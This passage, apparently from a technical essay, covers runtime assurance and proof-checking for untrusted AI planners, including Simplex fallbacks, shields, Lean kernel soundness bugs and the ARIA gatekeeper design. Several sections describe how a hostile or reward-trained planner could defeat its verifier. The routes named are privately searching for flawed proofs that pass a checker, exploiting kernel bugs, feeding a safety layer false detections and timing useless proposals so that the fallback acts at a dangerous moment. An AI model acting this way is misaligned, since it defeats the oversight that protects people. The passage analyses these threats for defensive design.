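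The proof also needs the run to have a last step, or something that plays the same role. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that a button gets pressed, no matter when. They use it to show what can go wrong when an agent trusts its own later reasoning, but the example also applies here. Suppose the fallback is to press the button at once, which is worth 1, and the planner proposes waiting one step. Waiting and then following the fallback is also worth 1, so the proposal passes. The planner can make the same proposal at every step, and if the run never ends, the agent never presses the button.

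If there is a final step, the agent has to press the button eventually, because waiting at that step is worth 0. Discounting also helps. If each step of delay makes a press worth 10% less, waiting is worth 0.9 and fails the test immediately. More generally, if rewards are bounded and discounted, everything after some distant step adds almost nothing, and the finite proof covers the steps before that.

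### Harm limits over many steps

Limiting the risk of harm at each step does not guarantee the same limit for the whole run. If every action carries a 1% risk of a crash, the chance of at least one crash in 100 actions is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Heck and colleagues find this problem in the usual shields for probabilistic safety, which block an action if it raises the probability of reaching a bad state by more than a chosen factor. In a two-step example with an overall limit of 10%, such a shield allows two actions that together exceed the limit. Whether the second action is acceptable depends on the first, which the shield does not record.

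Classical shields avoid the problem because they never allow any added risk. In effect, they apply a comparison test to harm instead of utility, so the backward proof covers them. But almost everything a robot does carries some risk, so such a shield may block most actions.

No shield can remove this tension completely. In a simple version of Heck and colleagues' counterexample, a coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms. In each room it can act safely or cause a certain disaster, and the overall probability of disaster must not exceed 50%. A robot that would cause a disaster in only one room, whichever it is, stays within the limit, but one that would do so in both is certain to end in disaster. The shield checks only the current room and action, so it can't distinguish these robots. To be safe, it must block the disastrous action in at least one room, which interferes with a robot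 that was within the limit. A verifier could do better if the planner had to submit its plan for both rooms before the toss, because a single proof could then cover both.

Heck and colleagues also build shields from recorded histories of states and actions. These shields are guaranteed to be safe and allow more actions as the record grows, but a permissive shield can require a very large record.

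A cruder method is to give the whole run a risk budget. Each accepted action uses up as much of the budget as it adds to the probability of a crash, assuming the fallback policy acts afterwards. Once the budget is used up, the verifier accepts only actions that add no risk. Adding up the increases, as with the margins above, shows that the run's crash risk is at most the fallback's own risk plus the budget. If the fallback has a 0.4% chance of crashing during a shift and the budget is 0.6%, the total is at most 1%. The method is stricter than necessary. With a budget of 50%, it would block the disaster in both coin-toss rooms, because once the robot is in either room, the disaster would raise the risk from 0 to 100%.

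## What makes a fallback policy safe

The comparison test and the risk budget both measure a plan against the fallback policy, so they protect a system only if its fallback is good. Fallenstein and Soares suggest that the fallback could be "do nothing", which suits a system at rest. For example, a parked warehouse robot that does nothing stays parked, which causes little harm unless somebody is waiting for it.

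For a moving system, "do nothing" is ambiguous. If it means that the controller stops sending commands, a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s and losing 0.1 m/s every second to friction rolls another 2 km before it stops. If it means standing still, the vehicle has to brake first, and an aeroplane in flight can't stand still. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up.

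Doing nothing can also cause harm when others depend on the system. A robot that stops may block a fire exit, or leave another robot to hold a heavy shelf by itself. A controller that stops cooling a cold store lets the food spoil. Designers therefore have to work out what doing nothing would lead to in each situation, as they would for any other policy.

A poor fallback also makes the comparison test easier to pass. Suppose a robot is carrying medicine that a patient needs urgently, and its fallback is to stop where it is, which is worth 0.05. A plan to deliver the medicine hours late, worth 0.06, passes. The same plan would fail if the fallback were to carry the medicine slowly along the main aisle, which is worth 0.50. The test can let through a plan with up to a 95% chance of destruction when the fallback is to stop, compared with 50% when it is to deliver slowly.

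### The Simplex architecture

Engineers already had a precise account of when a fallback is safe. It comes from the Simplex architecture, which Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi designed for upgrading industrial controllers. Sha (2001), in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, gives a more general case for it. He questions the common belief that software becomes robust when it contains several differently built programs, and proposes using something simple to keep complex software in check. The architecture has three parts:

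- An unverified, high-performance controller does the work in normal conditions. It is the planner.
- A simple, verified controller can keep the system safe. It is the fallback policy.
- A verified decision module chooses which of them acts in each control cycle.

The decision module does the verifier's job without needing a proof from the planner. It relies instead on facts about the fallback that engineers usually establish in advance.

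The most important of these facts is which states the fallback can still succeed from. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all safety constraints and operational limits. A state is recoverable if it is admissible and the fallback, starting there, keeps the system in recoverable states. A vehicle travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall one metre away is in an admissible state, since it hasn't hit anything, but not in a recoverable one.

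The decision module permits a proposed action only if the system will stay in admissible states until the next check and be in a recoverable state at that check. Suppose the system starts in a recoverable state. If the planner acts, the system will be recoverable at the next check, because the module permits only such actions. If the fallback acts, the system stays recoverable by definition. The same argument applies in every later cycle, so the system never enters an inadmissible state, whatever the planner proposes.

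Simplex requires that one particular fallback policy will avoid every bad state. This is stricter than the classical shield's condition, which requires only that some sequence of actions could still avoid them. A more capable fallback can recover from more states, so it gives the planner more freedom.

Engineers now call this general approach runtime assurance, in which a monitor can override an unverified controller while the system runs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes Simplex as the runtime layer for vehicles and robots that use foundation models.

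### A braking example

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle, and its fallback is to brake at 5 m/s² until it stops. The stopping distance from speed v with braking b is v²/(2b), so the vehicle needs 400/10 = 40 m to stop. A state is recoverable if the obstacle is further away than the stopping distance.

The decision module checks once a second. For each proposal, it adds the distance covered in the next second to the distance needed to stop after that:

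| Action for the next second | Distance covered | Speed afterwards | Distance to stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 17.5 m | 15 m/s | 22.5 m | 40.0 m |
| Hold speed | 20.0 m | 20 m/s | 40.0 m | 60.0 m |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 21.0 m | 22 m/s | 48.4 m | 69.4 m |

If the obstacle is 80 m away, the planner may accelerate the vehicle. At 65 m, the decision module blocks acceleration but allows the vehicle to hold its speed.

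A cruder check might test only whether the vehicle will hit the obstacle within the next second. At 65 m, it would allow the acceleration. The vehicle would then be 44 m from the obstacle and need 48.4 m to stop, so it would hit the obstacle at about 6.6 m/s even with the brakes fully on.

If better brakes let the fallback slow the vehicle at 8 m/s², accelerating and then stopping would take only 51.25 m, so the decision module could allow the acceleration at 65 m. On a wet road, however, the vehicle may brake less well than the calculation assumes, and a permitted action could then end in a crash.

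Some designers now consider the planner's freedom when they build the fallback. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) aim for the largest possible safe region and require the fallback to correct a dangerous course within a deadline, two goals they argue existing methods neglect.

### Fixed recoverable sets and proofs at run time

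The vehicle's recoverable states have a simple formula, but most systems are harder to analyse. One method is to look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity V that keeps falling while the fallback acts, like the energy of a swinging pendulum with friction. If V is below some level c, it stays below c under the fallback. If every state with V below c is admissible, all those states are recoverable, and the decision module only has to calculate V and compare it with c. Yang, Islam and colleagues find recoverable regions with barrier certificates, which are similar functions designed to prove safety.

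These sets are quick to check but often too small. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) explains that a common choice is the largest ellipsoid that passes the proof, which for nonlinear systems can leave out many states from which the fallback would recover. The decision module then takes control away from the planner earlier than necessary.

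The alternative is to construct a proof for the current situation while the system is running. Black-box Simplex, as Jäger and colleagues describe it, checks whole sequences of commands and uses a stored safe sequence if a check takes too long. In the braking example, with the obstacle 65 m away, the decision module could verify "hold speed for one second, then brake". The vehicle then holds its speed and stores the braking commands. If the next proposal fails or its check runs out of time, the vehicle brakes, which the earlier check has already shown to be safe from that point.

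Each sequence has its own proof, so nobody needs to verify the fallback for every state in advance. But these proofs take computation, and Jäger and colleagues say that accurate predictions for nonlinear systems usually take too long on a small onboard computer. A late proof need not endanger the vehicle, but it means the planner's sequence isn't used. In the suggester-verifier design, the planner finds the proof and the verifier only checks it, which should reduce the computation.

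Jäger and colleagues combine the two methods in a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. Before the robot set off, they computed a separate recoverable set for each range of path curvature. The computation took about 100 minutes for each version of the fallback. While driving, the robot estimates which curvatures lie ahead and treats a state as recoverable only if it belongs to the sets for all of them. A single fixed set would contain fewer states because it would have to work for every curvature. In tests on the real robot, the decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, within a 50-millisecond control cycle.

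The robot also had two fallback controllers. The slower one can recover from more states, but the faster one usually recovers sooner, so the robot can start with the slower one and switch to the faster one when that is safe. In 1,000 simulated runs with the planner's steering reversed for three seconds, the robot could drift an average of 0.44 m from its path before a fallback took over when both were available, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m when it had only one or the other. It never drifted more than 0.97 m.

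On an urban test track, the planner was a neural network trained to imitate a human driver. In three runs, a fallback took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path. These figures exclude the start and end of the route, where breaks in the planned path triggered extra interventions. Three runs are too few to estimate how often the system would fail.

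### Faults that the planner and fallback share

A fallback is no use if it fails along with the planner. Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026), in *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale*, therefore make independence one of the conditions for a Simplex-style wrapper to improve safety. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, point to nuclear plants, where the main worry about shared failures is a software fault present in every identical copy, and the established defence is to build the components differently. This is compatible with Sha's doubts about diversity, because a Simplex fallback is also simple enough to verify.

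Even a verified fallback can fail if it runs on the planner's computer. The safety guarantee requires the fallback and the decision module to run in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that an operating-system fault that crashes either of them can therefore make the system unsafe. *S3A* (2012) describes a version of Simplex that runs both on a separate processor. This version also accounts for possible malware in the planner, and its decision module monitors the state of the computer as well as the physical system.

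A fallback can also depend on the planner through shared information. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) studies a self-driving car whose planner detects obstacles with a neural network. A separate safety layer has a geometric detector that provably finds any obstacle tall enough for its distance. If the planner misses an obstacle, the safety layer brings the car to a full stop. But the safety layer doesn't detect lanes, so it may also stop for a harmless obstacle in the next lane. The planner detects lanes, but safety standards prohibit the safety layer from using such unverifiable outputs.

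Bansal and colleagues prove that the safety layer can use some of these outputs without losing its protection against missed obstacles. An output qualifies if it and the planner's obstacle detector are independent of each other. Lane detection qualifies, but an output that feeds into the obstacle detector doesn't, because a single fault could then cause errors in both the planner and the safety layer. The researchers tested this in simulation with an undetected obstacle in the neighbouring lane. The car never crashed, and it finished its route in one of ten runs with the original safety layer and in seven of ten when that layer also used lane information.

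The proof covers only cases in which lane detection works. Suppose lane and obstacle detection both fail, and each fault has a 50% chance of spreading along each link to another component. By the paper's formulas, the probability of a system failure is 75% without a safety layer, 50% with the original one, and 62.5% with one that uses lane information. The paper accepts the extra risk of using lane information because a car with faulty lane detection is in danger anyway. That risk is harder to accept with a hostile planner, which could report an obstacle in the wrong lane so that the safety layer ignores it.

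### Switching too late

The decision module has to hand over control while the fallback can still recover. A common method, according to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, is to shrink the recoverable set by a margin based on how far the state can move in one timestep. The fallback takes over as soon as the system leaves the smaller set. In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), the decision module similarly switches to the fallback if the system could leave its safe region before the next update.

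Looking one step ahead was enough for Jäger and colleagues' robot in a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, but it failed on the real robot. With a look-ahead of 0.05 seconds, the real robot's largest deviation from its path was between 5.4 and 11.4 m, depending on the set-up, and its limit was 1 m. With 0.5 seconds, the robot still had 3 violations in 43 interventions when it used both fallbacks. With 0.75 seconds, it stayed within 0.69 m in every test. The proof left out effects such as wheel slip. The researchers found a sufficient margin by trial and error, so the proof doesn't cover it.

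A longer look-ahead can also reduce interventions. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, simulated a car with faulty commands that made it skip checkpoints, enter restricted zones or use up its fuel budget. The car completed 44% of its missions without a monitor, and no more with a Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety. With a monitor that also predicted whether the mission could still be completed, it completed 73%. Having this monitor look four steps ahead instead of one raised the success rate from 52% to 72% and reduced fallbacks from about 17 per run to about 5.

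The fallback had taken over in all 30 missions that still failed. In 24 of them, the car also broke a basic driving-safety limit. The fallback slows the car and keeps it in its lane, which may not be enough in dense traffic. The monitor checked whether the mission could still be completed but not, as Simplex would require, whether this fallback could complete it.

### Repeated switching

Near the edge of the recoverable set, control can switch rapidly between the planner and the fallback, which engineers call chattering. The fallback brings the system just inside the edge, the planner pushes it back towards the edge, and the fallback takes over again. Chattering makes movements jerky and wears out motors, but the safety argument still holds because it applies to each cycle separately. A system can also stay within its limits without ever settling. Spotorno and colleagues note that stability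 under abrupt switching needs its own proof, for example one that relies on a limit on how often the system may switch.

The usual remedy is hysteresis, which requires the planner to meet a stricter condition to regain control than to keep it. In the braking example, the planner might regain control only when the stopping distance is less than 80% of the distance to the obstacle. Jäger and colleagues tried thresholds between 80% and 100% in simulation and found no systematic effect, probably because their robot's recoverable set extended well beyond the region where it handed control back.

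*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) avoids sudden changes by taking a weighted average of the two controllers' commands. However, the average of two safe commands can be unsafe. If the planner steers left around a pillar and the fallback steers right, the average may go straight into it. Jäger and colleagues say that this kind of problem makes such blends hard to prove safe.

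### A planner that keeps triggering the fallback

A planner can make useless proposals indefinitely, out of incompetence or on purpose. If the fallback is a full stop, the system makes no progress. Bansal and colleagues also placed an undetected obstacle in the car's own lane. The car crashed in all ten runs without a safety layer. With one, it stopped in time in every run but never finished its route, partly because the simulation ended whenever the car came to a full stop.

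Bansal and colleagues propose that the safety layer report which constraints the planner's proposal violated and request another. If the new proposal passes, the car follows it. Otherwise, the fallback acts. The safety guarantee holds in both cases. The car finished 29 of 39 runs in another simulator with a different planner, so the result isn't directly comparable with the earlier one. Bansal and colleagues say the method works only if the planner responds early enough.

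Letting a planner try again after a rejection helps if it is trying to pass, but a hostile planner can respond with another useless proposal. It can also choose when the fallback takes over. Suppose a van's fallback is to stop. If the planner makes a useless proposal while the van is on a level crossing, the van stops on the tracks. To prevent this, designers have to treat stopping on the crossing as unsafe, and let the van enter only when it has a verified sequence of actions that takes it all the way across. The fallback must be safe from every state the planner can reach, for as long as the fallback may have to act.

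Designers can reduce the loss by choosing a fallback that still does the job, only more slowly. A robot that falls back to carrying one parcel at a time still makes deliveries when its planner is useless. Designers can also count rejected proposals and replace a planner that fails too often.

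## Trusting the verifying theory and the proof checker

When the verifier accepts a proposal, the fallback policy no longer protects the system directly, so the designers depend on the theory in which the planner wrote its proof and on the program that checked it. An inconsistent theory would let the planner prove any target theorem, and a consistent but unsound theory could still let it prove false theorems, as in the example of the robot that circles forever instead of parking.

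Soundness is a strong assumption to make about a theory like ZFC, because many of its axioms concern infinite sets, and it is hard to say what would count as evidence that they are true. Consistency is a weaker assumption, and mathematicians have used ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction. But they cannot prove its consistency without assuming something more. Fallenstein and Soares note that the usual proof assumes a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a very large kind of infinite set whose existence cannot be proved in ZFC. Anyone who doubted ZFC would have little reason to accept this further assumption.

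### When consistency is enough

Designers need to assume only that the verifying theory is consistent if they choose target theorems of the right form. A property of numbers is decidable if a program can always determine, in finite time, whether a given number has it. For example, "the robot hits nobody in its first n seconds" is decidable if a program can simulate the robot's world exactly.

Suppose the target theorem says that every number has some decidable property D. If the verifying theory is consistent and contains enough arithmetic to carry out any finite calculation, it can prove this theorem only if the theorem is true:

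1. Suppose the theory proves "every number has D", but some number m lacks D.
2. Since D is decidable, a finite calculation shows that m lacks D.
3. The theory can reproduce that calculation line by line, so it proves "m lacks D".
4. It also proves "m has D", which follows from "every number has D".
5. The theory is therefore inconsistent, contrary to the assumption.

The argument works because one counterexample refutes a claim about all numbers. It doesn't extend to claims that something will eventually happen. The unsound theory in the parking example falsely proves that a certain program halts, and no finite calculation contradicts it, because however long the program has run, it might still halt later. Yet the same theory cannot falsely prove that a simulated robot never enters a closed aisle. Designers who are unsure whether their theory is sound should therefore ask for proofs that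 bad things never happen and that good things happen by a deadline. For example, they can safely ask for a proof that the robot parks within an hour, since simulating one hour shows whether it does.

### Discounted utility as a claim about all numbers

Fallenstein and Soares show how to turn one version of the comparison test into a claim about all numbers, although the test does not look like one. They do this to help an agent trust later versions of itself, but the change also reduces what designers have to believe about the theory.

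In this version, the agent receives some utility between 0 and 1 at each future step t, and utility at step t counts with a weight γ_t. The weights add up to a finite total c. With EU(o, a, t) as the expected utility at step t, the target theorem is

Σ γ_t · EU(o, a, t) ≥ Σ γ_t · EU(o, fallback(o), t)

where both sums run over every t from 0 onwards. Nobody can finish adding up an infinite sum, but the first part of it limits what the whole can be. After step T, the proposed action can earn at most the total remaining weight, which it would get if its utility were 1 at every later step. After step T′, the fallback earns at least 0. The target theorem is therefore equivalent to the following claim:

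For all T and T′, (the proposed action's sum up to T) + (the total weight after T) ≥ (the fallback's sum up to T′).

If the target theorem is true, this claim holds for every T and T′, because the left side is at least the action's full value and the right side is at most the fallback's. Conversely, if the claim holds for every T and T′, the target theorem is true, because the two sides approach these full values as T and T′ grow.

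Checking each case of the claim takes only a finite calculation, provided that the utilities, the weights and c are rational numbers that a program can compute. The total weight after T is c minus the sum of the weights up to T. A single number can encode both T and T′, so the claim has the form that the proof above requires.

For example, let the weights be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. A plan earns 0.4 at every step and the fallback earns 0.5, so any claim that the plan is better is false. The first four steps are enough to refute it, because they show that the plan is worth at most 0.4 × 15/16 + 1/16 ≈ 0.44, while the fallback is worth at least 0.5 × 15/16 ≈ 0.47. A theory that proved the false claim would contradict this calculation.

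The drawback is that a program must be able to compute expected utility, at least in principle, whereas the original design needs only a definition. Suppose a plan is worth 0.7 if a certain program halts and 0.5 if it runs forever, and the fallback is worth 0.6. An unsound theory that falsely proves the program halts will also prove the plan passes. The program that computes expected utility need not be fast enough to run, because the planner can often prove the comparison in fewer steps than the computation would take.

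### What a false proof can cost

Fallenstein and Soares do not estimate the remaining risk, but the expected loss from it can be bounded. Let p be the probability that the planner gets a false comparison accepted because of a flaw in the theory or the checker. When that happens, the agent may get as little as 0 where the fallback would have got as much as 1. Otherwise, the agent does at least as well as its fallback. The agent's expected utility is therefore at least the fallback's minus p. For example, if the fallback's expected utility is 0.50 and p is 1%, the agent's is at least 0.49.

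The bound also covers a whole run whose total utility lies between 0 and 1, if p is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one false comparison during the run. To see why, we can imagine a second robot that behaves like the real one until the verifier is about to accept a false comparison, and uses its fallback from then on. Every action it takes passes a true comparison, so it does at least as well as the fallback alone. The two robots behave differently with probability p, and the real one then scores at most 1 lower.

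A loss of 0.01 can represent a 1% chance of catastrophe. If "do nothing" is worth 0.999, the comparison test limits a plan's chance of destruction to 0.1%. A p of 1% could add another 1 percentage point to that chance, ten times the limit.

The size of p depends on how the planner behaves. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts one in a million of the flawed proofs that careless authors write. For a planner that makes an occasional honest mistake, p is tiny. But a planner with its own copy of the checker can test flawed proofs in private and submit only one that passes. If it tried such proofs at random, it would have a 63% chance of finding one that passes within a million attempts, and would almost certainly find one within ten million. A planner that can read the checker's code may be able to construct one without guessing.

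A planner can learn to do this without being hostile. *A more robust RL pipeline?* (GasStationManager, 2025) raises this problem on a forum for users of Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Developers commonly train AI provers by rewarding them whenever a checker accepts a proof. If the checker has a flaw, a prover that explores enough will find it, and the training will reward the prover for using it. The discussion followed an exploit found by one prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

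GasStationManager suggests that the training set include some theorems known to be false, because a "proof" of one would reveal that the checker is faulty. But if developers discard every prover they catch this way, they may be left with provers that have learned to avoid the traps. Jason Rute, another contributor, questions whether there will always be bugs to find, since a small, heavily inspected checker offers little to attack.

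### Proof-carrying code and the trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold, and keeping it small is one way to lower p. Necula designed proof-carrying code with this aim, for computers that run programs from unknown sources. It has three stages:

1. **Certification.** The host computer's owner publishes a safety policy. From the program and the policy, the program's author derives a formula called the verification condition. If the formula is provable, the program obeys the policy. The author attaches a proof of it.
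2. **Validation.** The host derives the verification condition again for itself and checks the proof.
3. **Execution.** The host runs the program as often as it likes, with no further checks.

The host derives the condition itself, just as the verifier writes out the target theorem, so that the author can't prove something easier instead. The author can still help with the hard parts. If a program contains a loop, the host needs an invariant, a statement that remains true each time the loop repeats. Finding one can be hard, so the author can supply it. In Necula's example, a short program that adds up the numbers in a list, the invariant is that one register still holds a list and another holds a whole number. The host does not have to trust this invariant, because the verification condition also requires proof that it holds at the start and that every repetition preserves it.

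Necula says the host has to trust only the simple validation algorithm and the soundness of its safety policy, but the trusted code can be long. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report in *AGORA* that one system for Java programs has 23,000 lines of code in the component that derives verification conditions. Foundational proof-carrying code, a later variant, removes that component from the trusted base and relies on basic mathematical logic, but Chen and colleagues say it works only for systems based on types.

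Chen and colleagues' system leaves complex program analysis to untrusted parties and checks the results with a small validator. For one sandboxing policy, this made the policy-specific part of the trusted base 72% smaller than in an earlier verifier. Automatic solvers must then decide the resulting formulas, and these solvers can have soundness bugs. Chen and colleagues therefore pay outsiders to look for errors instead of trusting any single solver. This gives weaker assurance than a checked proof because it depends on honest and capable people taking part.

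### Bugs in proof checkers

Most proof assistants, which are programs for writing and checking formal proofs, also try to keep their trusted base small. Abrahamsson (2022), in *A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic*, explains the method, which comes from LCF. The program represents theorems as a special data type that only a few functions, one for each basic rule of the logic, can create. The rest of the program must call these functions to obtain a theorem, so a mistake in a search method can waste time but cannot produce a false theorem. Many proof assistants have a small core, called the kernel, that does the checking everything else relies on.

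Even kernels have bugs. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* says people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. Lean had several in the summer of 2026. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel.

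Three days after the release that fixed this bug, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. According to the developers' explanation, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda, an independently written kernel, did check that part, but a week-old version had an unrelated bug. Kumar's proof passed both kernels because the part that Lean's skipped contained something that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the bug in Lean's kernel because its developers had ported the relevant code.

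In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a flaw outside the kernel that made Lean display a nonsensical proof as correct. The flaw affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. The researchers found it while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new code review method.

Lean's developers describe the Collatz bug as a mistake in the program, not in the underlying logic. None of these cases gives a reason to doubt a verifying theory, so the checker is probably a greater risk for designers than the axioms are.

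### Checking proofs from an adversary

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. The strictest check it recommends is a tool called comparator, which Lean's developers built to support a series of AI mathematics competitions, according to Lean's *Comparator*.

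To use comparator, someone writes the theorem in a trusted file, and the prover submits a separate file that contains the same theorem with a proof. Rute (2025), in *FRO's new verifier*, asked the tool's developer, Henrik Böving, how it works. Böving treats the submitted file as "arbitrarily evil". Comparator does the following:

1. It builds the submitted file in a sandbox, which restricts what the file can do to the rest of the computer.
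2. It exports the finished proof as data.
3. It checks that the theorem matches the one in the trusted file and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
4. It runs the kernel on the proof.

A verifier for an untrusted planner needs similar precautions. A Lean file can run arbitrary commands while Lean builds it, so without a sandbox, the planner could act on the world before anyone had checked its proof. If the planner could add its own axioms, it would in effect choose its own verifying theory.

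Comparator also allows a theorem to contain a blank for the prover to fill in, which creates another loophole. If the blank is meant to hold whether a conjecture is true, the prover can fill it with the conjecture itself and then prove that the two are equivalent. Lean's documentation therefore calls for an additional check of such answers, possibly by a human. The suggester-verifier design avoids this loophole because its target theorem has to name a specific action.

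These precautions make checking slow. The central part of comparator was only 176 lines long when Böving described it, but one check took about 20 seconds on a single processor core, mostly because of the security measures. He guessed that AI training would need checks of a second or less. Developers may therefore train provers with a faster, less careful checker, and Rute warned that the provers could then learn to exploit its weaknesses without anyone noticing. A 20-second wait before each action would also make a robot useless for many tasks.

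According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), Comparator blocked attacks that used the bug Hulin had found, but not those that used the bug behind the Collatz disproof. Comparator's users can now require a proof to pass nanoda as well as Lean's own kernel, so a false proof has to get past both. If a planner had an independent 10% chance of finding a usable flaw in each kernel, its chance of defeating both would be at most 1%.

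The true probability is probably higher, because a planner that can find one flaw is more likely to be able to find another. The two bugs behind the Collatz disproof came to light within about a week of each other. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean's kernel, suggested that this was because strong new models could find such bugs. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report of the bug in nanoda.

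Lean (2026) encourages people to write independent kernels, because a disagreement between two kernels can expose a bug in one of them. A verifier can therefore use the fallback policy whenever its kernels disagree, though this will sometimes reject a good plan. Lean's Kernel Arena tests independent checkers on valid and invalid proofs. In one round, the official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97 invalid proofs, but 9 of the 36 checkers accepted at least one. A checker that passes these tests may still have a flaw that nobody has thought to test for, and a planner could find it.

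### Checkers with proofs of their own

Designers can prove a checker correct instead of testing it. Abrahamsson and his co-workers built Candle, a proof assistant for a formal language called higher-order logic. They proved in HOL4, an existing proof assistant, that everything Candle presents as a theorem is true. Their result applies to Candle's machine code because they compiled it with CakeML, a compiler that is itself proved to preserve the behaviour of programs.

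Abrahamsson also built a smaller program that reads a finished proof from a file, checks each step with Candle's kernel and reports whether the proof is valid. It too has a correctness proof that covers its machine code, and it is close to the verifier that a suggester-verifier design needs.

Proofs about plans may involve long calculations, which can be slow to check one logical step at a time. Lean can run compiled code for these, but its users must then trust the compiler, and comparator cannot check the resulting proofs. Candle has a fast method of calculation that is verified. Abrahamsson says that other proof assistants generally offer either slow, safe calculation or fast calculation that relies on unverified code.

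Candle's correctness proof depends on HOL4, which could also have bugs. But the people who wrote that proof were trying to get it right, so designers can judge its risk by how often honest authors make mistakes that HOL4 misses. The planner can attack only Candle, and it would need a flaw that the proof failed to rule out. Designers who use Candle still have to trust that the hardware executes machine code as the proof assumes and that higher-order logic is sound. HOL4 uses the same logic, so by Gödel's theorem, it can't prove that soundness without an additional assumption.

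## Trusting the world model and the specification

A proof checker, however reliable, only checks whether a theorem follows from its definitions. If the definition of expected utility (EU) assumes a dry floor and the floor is wet, the planner can submit a valid proof that a plan is safe, and the robot can still crash. Designers therefore also have to trust the world model and the specification. The world model, a formal description of the environment, must give the right consequences for each action. The specification must correctly state which consequences are safe or valuable. Fallenstein and Soares combine the two in EU.

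### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, treat the two separately. They define a family of designs in which an AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which depends on three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world. It has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification.
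- The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. Ideally, the people affected decide together how much risk it allows.
- The verifier produces the guarantee that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

Without a world model, a verifier can only prove how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. It could prove that a robot never sends its motors a command above 2 m/s, but not that the robot never injures anyone, because injuries depend on where people are and how they move.

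This definition is broader than the suggester-verifier design. It does not require a fallback policy, and the guarantee can cover a whole system or a single output. The verifier can also find the proof, which the suggester-verifier design leaves to the planner.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if designers succeeded in building it. These are some of the levels:

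| Component | Scale | Low level | Middle level | High level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0–5 | Trained black-box simulator (1) | Causal models that human experts have fully audited (3) | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws (4) |
| Specification | 0–7 | Human judges' intuitions (1) | Logical formulas that use neural networks to recognise some concepts (4) | Everything people might want, in all contexts (7) |
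| Verifier | 0–10 | Ad hoc testing (1) | Automated search for inputs that cause failures (4) | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure (9) |

The scales do not measure feasibility. Designers are far from being able to write a specification of everything people might want. Level 5 for world models means having no world model, because the system must meet its specification in every possible world. Dalrymple and colleagues require a verifier at level 8 or above for a strong guarantee.

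A high level in one component does not make up for a low level in another. A level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator gives a sound bound on what happens in the simulator, but the warehouse may behave quite differently. Designers can still use different levels for different parts of the world, such as a rigorous model of a robot's sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

### The gatekeeper design

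The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, set out to build a system of this kind in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original thesis, proposed a "gatekeeper" that works roughly as follows:

1. AI models help human experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, along with specifications of safety and success. The experts audit the result.
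2. Developers adapt a powerful AI model into a controller for one task, in a form that is easy to verify.
3. AI models search for a proof that the controller keeps the probability of harm below a limit, and a formally verified checker checks the proof.
4. The controller goes into use with a backup policy, which takes over when verification of the main policy fails. The backup performs less well but has stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations.

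In the suggester-verifier design, every proposed action needs its own proof, whereas the gatekeeper can verify a controller once, before anyone uses it. The thesis also allows a version that verifies decisions while the system runs, because proving every possible case in advance may take too much computation.

One specification in the thesis limits the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. To apply it, we fix everything unknown, such as the weather and where people walk, and compare what happens when the AI acts with what happens when it does nothing. Suppose someone gets hurt in 4% of cases if the AI does nothing, and in an entirely separate 3% if it acts. A test that compared the overall risks would accept the AI, because it makes injuries less common. Under the thesis's rule, the AI causes harm in 3% of cases, so it fails if the limit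 is 1%. An AI that does nothing always passes, however many accidents it could have prevented.

### What ARIA changed in 2025 and 2026

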